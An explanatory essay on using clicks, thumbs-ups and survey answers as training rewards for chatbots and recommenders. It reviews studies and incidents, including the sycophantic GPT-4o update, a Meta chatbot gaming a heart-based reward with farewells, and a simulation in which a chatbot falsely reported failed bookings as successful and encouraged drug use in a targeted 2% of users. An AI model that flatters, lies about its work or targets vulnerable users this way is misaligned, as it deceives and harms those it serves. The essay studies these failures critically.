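Even a complete record of what users do can mislead, because people sometimes choose things they don't want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having an impulsive part, "system 1", and a considered part, "system 2". If the current item appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. The paper treats system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants, and assumes that the platform wants to satisfy them.

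Four quantities determine the outcome. Each item has an average value v to system 2 for as long as it wants more, and the time spent on each item would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. System 1 forces another item with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. A session therefore has a wanted part, averaging 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, averaging p/(1 − p) items:

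expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.80 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
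| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 28 |
| Too moreish | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same average session length, but the user gets 28 times as much value in one as in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it can change only moreishness, it will see engagement rise steadily until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the engagement-maximising point in that situation gives the user zero value.

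They also identify the only two ways in which the content that maximises engagement can be worse for users than the best available content. Either it is more moreish, or it keeps system 2 interested for longer while giving less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. Engagement can therefore mislead even when nobody acts on impulse.

In other conditions engagement is a good guide. If no content has p above α, and all content is within β of the same value v₀, maximising engagement costs the user at most

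2β × (session length at the user's best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a five-item session, that is about 1.2, compared with a total value of around 10. A platform can also look for problems by asking users how worthwhile their sessions were. If the ratings rise with session length up to a point and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

The simple model draws every item from the same distribution and assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Its most contestable assumption is that the considered judgement is always right. Someone who feels vaguely guilty about an hour of comedy clips may still have been better off for watching them. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for moreish content that is also enjoyable, but their model still attributes that enjoyment to system 2.

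### The defence of a single number

The formal arguments above all measure the loss against another single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues use average utility, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the sum of the attributes, and Kleinberg and colleagues use system 2's expected value. A defender of scalar rewards can accept all their theorems and reply that developers should find a better number.

The best theoretical support for this reply comes from expected-utility theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to systems that act over many steps. They start from four axioms about a person's preferences:

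- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

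Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the average of a single number represents them. This holds for any number of underlying dimensions, so one number can represent the preferences of someone who cares about relevance, effort, novelty and honesty, as long as their trade-offs obey the axioms.

A single satisfaction number may have to depend on the whole history of the interaction. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom for a reward that depends only on the latest step. Under this axiom, adding the same step before two possible histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed, non-negative factor. A viewer who wants variety would violate the axiom, because they prefer a comedy after a thriller and a thriller after a comedy, so the first film reverses their preference about the second. The usual fix is to include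 the earlier films in the reward model's input, and the output can still be one number.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is often cited on the same side. It says that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and lists thumbs-up buttons and surveys among the possible sources of reward. However, its main hypothesis is that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. A footnote separates this from the claim that a reward can represent every goal. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be only weak evidence about whether a thumbs-up captures satisfaction.

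In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue against Silver and colleagues, among other objections, that some goals have no scalar representation. They note that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs, and they give the example of lexicographic preferences, which rank one quality strictly above another. For instance, a user might always want the more honest reply and consider relevance only to break ties. Such preferences violate continuity, because no gain in relevance makes up for even a tiny chance of less honesty.

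When scores are coarse, a single number can preserve the ranking of a user who puts honesty first and uses relevance only to break ties. If both are scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5, the formula 10 × honesty + relevance ranks individual replies as the user would. The formula fails for policies because their average honesty can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, which a difference in relevance can outweigh.

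Limits on an average are probably a more common difficulty. Suppose a company wants the most relevant replies possible while keeping average honesty at 3 out of 5 or higher. Policy A scores 3 for relevance and 3 for honesty, while policy B scores 5 and 2. The company must choose A, since B breaks the rule. Now suppose that half of all traffic goes to a third policy with scores of 3 and 5. If A handles the other half, the averages are 3 and 4. If B does, they are 4 and 3.5, which satisfies the rule with higher relevance, so the company should now choose B. This reversal violates independence, and a system that maximises an average reward cannot reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that the hypothesis does not cover such goals. Companies and regulators do set limits on average error rates, and may have good reasons to, although one could take the reversal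 as evidence that the company's rule is irrational.

Vamplew and colleagues also make practical arguments that apply even to people whose preferences obey every axiom. The film assistant's two replies had reward vectors (5, 2, 2, 5) and (3, 5, 4, 2), which both add up to 14 with equal weights. Doubling the weight on low effort, for a user in a hurry, changes the totals to 16 and 19, while doubling the weight on honesty changes them to 19 and 16. A developer can calculate these new totals from the vectors but not from the two 14s. Separate scores also help to explain a bad recommendation, by showing whether the system misjudged honesty or gave it too little weight.

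In principle, a reward model could take the user's situation as an input and give a different single number in each case, but the developer would then need feedback from every situation that matters. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the right scalar may exist even if no one can construct it, and that listing several objectives is usually easier than finding one formula that captures them all.

### Replies that a user can't rank

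Completeness may be the least plausible of the axioms for satisfaction. A user asked to choose between an honest reply and an easy one might reasonably say that neither is better but that they aren't equally good. A preference pair has no label for this answer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers commonly discard such cases as noise, although the refusal to choose shows where two objectives conflict.

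Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives the person four possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each option has a utility on each of d dimensions. If δ is the list of differences between the two options, the four answers receive these scores:

- first better: half the sum of δ
- second better: minus half the sum of δ
- equally good: α
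- incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of δ) + β.

The model exponentiates each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. The constants α and β set how readily the person says "equal" or "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict between dimensions. The standard deviation is zero when one option leads by the same amount on every dimension, and large when each option wins on some of them.

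The table applies the formula to three pairs, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. The first pair is the film assistant's two replies, whose differences are 2, −3, −2 and 3.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two film replies | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 97.2% |
| Two identical replies | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| First reply better by 2 on all four | 93.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

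An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that used the sum of the four scores would predict a 50–50 split for the first and second pairs. It would treat a serious conflict between honesty and effort the same as no difference.

This extra detail makes training harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score difference, which means, roughly, that it has no false minima where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a convex loss for all four answers. Developers using their method must also choose the number of dimensions in advance. And the label "incomparable" doesn't distinguish a conflict from other causes, such as missing information or a confusing question.

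A chatbot usually has to send one reply even if the user considers the options incomparable, so it still needs a way to choose. But a system could respond to a conflict between qualities differently from a tie. It could ask the user which quality matters more tonight or, if it is a recommender, show both films.

### Which arguments count against the scalar itself

One way to sort the arguments against a single number is to ask whether each would still hold if the developer had the ideal number, and whether separate scores would solve the problem it raises.

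| Problem | Would the right single number solve it? | Would separate scores solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| A label records little | Yes | Only with more informative feedback |
| Hidden context | Yes, if average utility is the right goal | Partly, when the hidden factor is the dimension and not the person |
| Omitted attributes | Yes | Only if the missing attribute gets a score |
| Impulsive choices | Yes | Only if one score measures considered value |
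| Strict priorities and limits on averages | No | Yes, with a suitable rule for combining them |
| Incomparable replies | No | Yes, though the system must still choose |
| Weights that change later | Only with new feedback or retraining | Yes |

The four main arguments are therefore mostly about the data. Hidden context is the least clear case, because average utility means adding up different people's satisfaction on a common scale, and no amount of feedback can show that this is the fair way to treat a minority that cares a great deal. The arguments against the scalar itself depend on people having preferences that break the axioms. Such preferences seem realistic, but it is hard to say how often they matter when someone chooses a film.

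For most developers, the stronger reason to keep separate scores is that they don't have the ideal number and will probably have to revise whatever they use instead. Revising it is much easier when they still have the separate scores.

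## What happens when clicks or thumbs are used as the reward?

Several companies have used users' reactions to train chatbots or rank feeds and have published some of the results. The best-known problem is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

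The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

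Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In an invented example, the primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while a thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The honest reply leads by 0.6 on the primary reward alone, but by only 0.1 on the sum of the two. If the policy was equally likely to give either reply at the start, and β is 5, adding the thumbs reward makes the policy flatter much more often, because the honest reply drops from 20 times as likely as the flattering one to 1.6 times as likely.

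Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises the score both in training and in the test meant to catch mistakes. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' positive signals and later called that decision wrong.

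By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's shorter statement of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future. It also mentions that the company already used thumbs ratings in training, so the April change was probably in how directly those ratings entered the reward.

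### When a predicted reaction becomes the target

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

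They then trained three copies of a chatbot, each with the same reward weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but a different weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test, but hearts are so rare that the smaller gain is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

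The trained chatbots became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. One trained model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model also seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

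The correlation of 0.95 came from chatbots not directly trained to collect hearts. It shows that the reward model predicted reactions to ordinary replies well, but it is weaker evidence about replies optimized to score highly on that model.

Another Meta team was more wary of such predictions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from annotators' preference pairs. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

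These two predictions looked promising in a small study. They largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. But Nie and colleagues judged all such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

| Bias | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skip the clarifying question and rate the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
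| Ending bias | Give a thumbs-up as they leave, when pleasantries are common | To prefer flattery and farewells |
| Uneven label ratios | Rate some uses, such as romantic role-play or image generation, more positively than others | To recognise the use instead of judging the reply |
| Confounding context | React partly to earlier turns | To score the mood so far instead of the latest reply |

Delayed feedback and ending bias seem the most dangerous, because a policy can exploit them by answering too soon or wishing the user good night. Uneven ratios mostly waste the signal, unless a reply can move the conversation towards a use that people rate more generously. A reward model that merely recognises romantic role-play gives the same bonus to every candidate reply to a romantic prompt, so the bonus can't affect which candidate wins. Confounding context has a similar effect, since all the candidates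 follow the same earlier turns.

The team also had a failed launch, version 12. Version 11 had raised engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the product, by 4.47%, and depth, the amount of use among those who use it at all, by 18.2%. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Yet a reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of such comparisons. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and try to stay below 65%.

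Version 12's failure is weaker evidence against thumbs than it may appear. The win rates apparently come from preference models, which learn from trained annotators, so the failure suggests that developers can over-optimise a carefully collected reward too. Nie and colleagues cite the failure and the four biases as reasons for restricting the behaviour models, but they don't isolate those models' contribution to it.

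The developers used the thumbs-up and continuation scores only to rank samples. They generate several replies to each prompt, keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold, and fine-tune the next version on the replies they kept. Because the policy imitates a fixed set of replies, it has less opportunity to search for new ways to raise the score. This protection is only partial. Han and colleagues also trained by picking the best of four replies, but they repeated this over roughly 10,000 steps, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye.

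### How a mild preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a bias in people's choices becomes a larger bias in a chatbot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model. The analysis covers prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, so each reply either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

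1. People compare agreeing replies with correcting ones. For each such pair, let P be the probability that they prefer the agreeing reply. The average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs is the bias, B.
2. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry model. Its score gaps are log-odds, so if it fits exactly, agreeing replies score higher than correcting ones by B on average.
3. Because training reweights replies by exp(β × r), agreement becomes more common if the average of that factor is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When β is small, this simply means that B is positive.

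Suppose people prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every pair, which makes the reward gap log(1.5), or about 0.41. If the chatbot originally agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, it will agree 27% of the time after training with β = 1, 65% with β = 5 and 94% with β = 10. If the original chatbot never agrees, it will still never agree after training.

B can be negative even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, people prefer it in 54% of comparisons overall. B is still about −0.09, because the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs the slight preference for agreement in the other nine.

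Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common. On the rest, it made agreement rarer, so optimising more strongly for these reward models' scores often improves accuracy.

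Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × r) over the original chatbot's agreeing and correcting replies. In the example above, λ is 0.41, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy. However, Shapira and colleagues only derive it mathematically, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and false beliefs during training.

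They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, since that person may share the mistake. A thumbs-up nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

It is less clear how strongly people prefer agreement in practice. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons:

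| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter.

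That seems right, but a weak preference in the data can still have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the example above. The comparison is rough, since these figures include many valid claims and small differences in agreeableness.

Sycophancy can also arise without any bias in human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated judges. When the judges' scoring criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the criteria suppressed those values. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

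### Harm to a few users

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had studied a more extreme version of the problem in simulation. Language models played the users and rated a chatbot's replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the positive and negative ratings. In one setting, where a booking tool always failed and the simulated user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

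In a later experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement in therapy-like conversations. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it behaved normally with everyone else. Harm like this is easy to miss in the average thumbs-up rate, which rises slightly if 2% of users receive dangerous advice and like it.

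The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

Williams and colleagues simulated all of their users and acknowledge that some of the resulting feedback is unrealistic. Their results show what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users reward such replies.

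### What engagement ranking promotes

With feeds, researchers can ask people whether they wanted the posts that a platform selected for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users this in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

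The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also built a chronological feed from the ten most recent tweets by accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

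| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

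Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. But users rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed. They slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, so the ranking did capture something they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also reordered the roughly 20 tweets by each person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might get different results. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study measured immediate reactions at a single point in time.

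A later study of the same platform, now called X, suggests that some kinds of engagement are better guides than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared 715 Americans' stated values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. On average, people's values correlated at 0.302 with the content posted by accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with what the algorithm promoted from that content.

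The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to object. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, if every other action counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement include only 961 actions, which implies about 65 replies.

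### The signal, its weight or the checks

Thumbs and similar signals probably do contain useful information. OpenAI still considers its thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-downs, 7% lower. These correlations may arise because people who already like a chatbot both praise it and return to it, but they would be surprising if the reactions were mostly noise.

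A signal can be informative on average and still be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a user may press thumbs-down because the chatbot corrected them or properly refused a request. Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias.

Han and colleagues' experiment offers the best evidence about the effect of weight, because their three chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts. Obvious manipulation of the reward appeared only at a weight of 0.3, but the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled at 0.1. A lower weight reduced the damage, though the signal still pushed replies in the same direction. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which might work better than adding them to the reward with a small weight.

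Some problems have causes other than the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before their reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

The clearest fault in the GPT-4o case is the missing sycophancy test, since a good one could have stopped the launch whatever the cause. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs reward contributed, because the company released several changes together. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward and with it at several weights, then compare the versions on tests that don't depend on whether users liked the replies.

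## How do recommenders put survey answers into the reward?

Recommenders can rely less on clicks by asking users how satisfied they were. The answers contain information that behaviour lacks. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2025) compared more than two million survey ratings with how much of each item the user had finished. Users who finished more of an item typically rated it higher, but users who finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

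Survey answers are hard to use in the reward because they are rare. With a response rate of about 2%, the platform gets only one rating for every few thousand engagement records. If developers added the ratings to the reward wherever they had them, almost all of the reward would still come from engagement.

The usual method is satisfaction imputation, in which developers train a model on the few survey answers they have and use it to predict how users would have rated the items they weren't asked about. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms do this, and that some have found the same model works better on certain types of content than on others. Imputation also doesn't collect any new opinions, so if nothing in the data distinguishes a misleading video from an accurate one, both get the same imputed rating, even if users would feel very differently about them.

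### Multiplying engagement by predicted satisfaction

The Google system dates back to a workshop paper by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. Its policy is a candidate generator, which picks items for a later ranker to sort. REINFORCE, the training method, goes through logged recommendations and raises the probability of each recommended item in proportion to the reward that followed. Imputed satisfaction enters that reward in three steps:

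1. A neural network summarises the user's history and current context. The policy uses this summary to choose items.
2. An extra output, the imputation head, combines the summary with information about an item. It predicts p, the probability that the user would give the item four or five stars out of five.
3. The reward for the item is engagement × g(p), where g is a rule for converting the probability into a multiplier.

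The head can learn from few ratings because plentiful engagement data has already trained the summary it uses. The head's errors don't change the summary, so a few odd ratings can't disrupt the policy. The developers also train the policy on engagement alone until the head is accurate enough to use.

The simplest choice is g(p) = p. In live tests this reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. A threshold worked better, with g(p) = p if p is above 0.75 and zero otherwise. The table compares the two rules, with minutes watched as the measure of engagement.

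| Minutes watched | p | Reward with g(p) = p | Reward with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Under plain multiplication, the longer, less satisfying video in the first row gets a higher reward than the one in the second. The threshold reverses this order, but it also makes the reward very sensitive to small errors near 0.75, as the last two rows show.

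This sensitivity makes accurate probabilities important, but they are harder to get because most survey answers are positive. A model could score well by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore counted each unsatisfied answer several times in training, and weights of 3 and 5 worked best. But this lowers all the predictions. A video that satisfies 90% of users has odds of 9 to 1, and a weight of 3 cuts them to 3 to 1, or 75%, which no longer exceeds the threshold. The developers correct the predictions afterwards by rescaling them to match the share of satisfied answers in the survey.

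Their offline tests raise two doubts about what the head learns. Adding the time a user spent on an item improved the predictions considerably, so imputed satisfaction partly measures engagement again. The user summary alone predicted ratings as well as all the item features together, so the head is partly predicting who gives high ratings. That doesn't help to choose between two items for the same person. With a fixed threshold, the policy could also learn little from the histories of harsh raters, because few of their predictions would exceed 0.75. But combining the user summary with the item features improved accuracy, so the head also learns something about the items.

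The live test ran for over a month against the same candidate generator trained on engagement alone.

| Outcome | Change | How Google measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% | Engagement combined with another model's predictions |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% | Engagement combined with another model's predictions |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% | Survey |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% | Survey |
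| Likes | +0.53% | User actions |
| Dislikes | −1.11% | User actions |
| Dismissals | −3.03% | User actions |

Satisfied engagement, the main measure of success, depends partly on predictions from a second model. Google uses this model because survey answers are too sparse to measure small changes well. It has a different architecture and largely different inputs from the imputation head, but both predict survey answers, so they may share some mistakes. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that one design choice may have worked better because it made the head's training more like the second model's.

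The bottom rows of the table are more reassuring because likes, dislikes and dismissals all moved in the right direction, even though the imputation head didn't use them as inputs or training labels. Real survey answers also improved, although the paper gives no confidence intervals for those changes. These results are good evidence that the new reward slightly improved users' immediate reactions. Google changed only one of several candidate generators, which probably limited the effect.

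### Training the ranker on the answers themselves

An imputed reward depends on the accuracy of a second model. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou object that developers often train such models offline, which makes them slow to respond to new survey answers. Their alternative, EASQ, removes the imputed score from the formula that ranks videos. Their objection applies less to the Google system, which trains the head and policy together on data less than a day old.

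EASQ adds a small set of parameters to the ranker that only survey answers can change. A separate satisfaction output uses them to learn which videos got "satisfied" answers and which got "dissatisfied" ones. A further training penalty then transfers what it has learned to the ranker:

penalty = log(1 + exp(−0.1 × (G_ranker − G_satisfaction))).

Each G is the logarithm of the ratio of the satisfying video's score to the unsatisfying video's score. The penalty is therefore largest when the ranker separates the two videos much less than the satisfaction output does. The penalty adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Kuaishou uses only the ranker's own score to rank videos for users. Developers still have to decide how much survey answers should count, which they do by setting the penalty's weight during training.

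In offline tests, EASQ ranked videos more accurately than Li and colleagues' own reconstruction of Google's imputation method. On NDCG@5, which measures the quality of the top five results on a scale from 0 to 1, EASQ scored 0.373 against 0.348 in one part of the app and 0.378 against 0.355 in another. In a seven-day live test in the same two settings, EASQ raised satisfied answers by 0.93% and 0.53% and cut dissatisfied ones by 0.65% and 1.13%. But the live test compared EASQ with Kuaishou's existing ranker, so it doesn't show that training directly on the answers works better than imputing them.

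### Meta's interest survey

Asking users whether they are satisfied produces an overall judgement. Facebook's User True Interest Survey instead measures one dimension with the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta shows the question in randomly chosen viewing sessions.

The model that predicts these answers is small because Meta builds it on top of the main ranking model. The survey model takes the main model's predictions of likes, shares and other actions, along with new information about the user and the video, and learns to combine them into a probability that the video matches the user's interests. It needs relatively few survey answers because it doesn't have to learn about users and videos from scratch.

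Meta uses the probability at several stages. In late ranking, Meta adds it as a term in the scoring formula, which gives likely matches a modest boost and demotes unlikely ones. Earlier, Meta uses it to revise each user's interest profile and find more candidates that fit. Meta also trains some of the retrieval models to approximate the survey model's predictions, so that suitable videos reach the ranker.

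Against real survey answers, the model did better than Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest. Meta reports the following results:

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that are real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the method finds | 45.4% | 66.1% |

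These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were real matches. The old rules were therefore worse than they look, because labelling every video a mismatch would have been about 61% accurate. Out of 1,000 videos, roughly 393 would be real matches. The old rules would mark 369 videos as matches, of which about 178 would be correct. The new model would mark 411, of which about 260 would be correct. The new model is clearly better, but it would still produce about 150 false matches.

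The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking users, because the new model also had better inputs and combined them more flexibly than a fixed rule. But the survey was needed to discover how poor the old rules were.

Meta then tested the system on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also says that every use of the model it tried improved user retention, but doesn't say by how much. The gains in survey ratings come from users' own answers rather than another model's predictions, but they don't show whether users were more satisfied in other ways, because Meta trained the system to improve answers to that same survey question.

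Interests are also an imperfect guide to what someone wants to watch right now. Someone who likes cooking may not want a particular recipe at that moment. *CLEAR* (2026) found that among Instagram viewers who had declared at least one interest, recommendations that matched a declared interest had a like rate of 11.55%, compared with 9.90% for other recommendations. But viewers also skipped the matching videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points. This comparison wasn't an experiment, and the matching videos may have differed in other ways.

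### Asking users whether they will return

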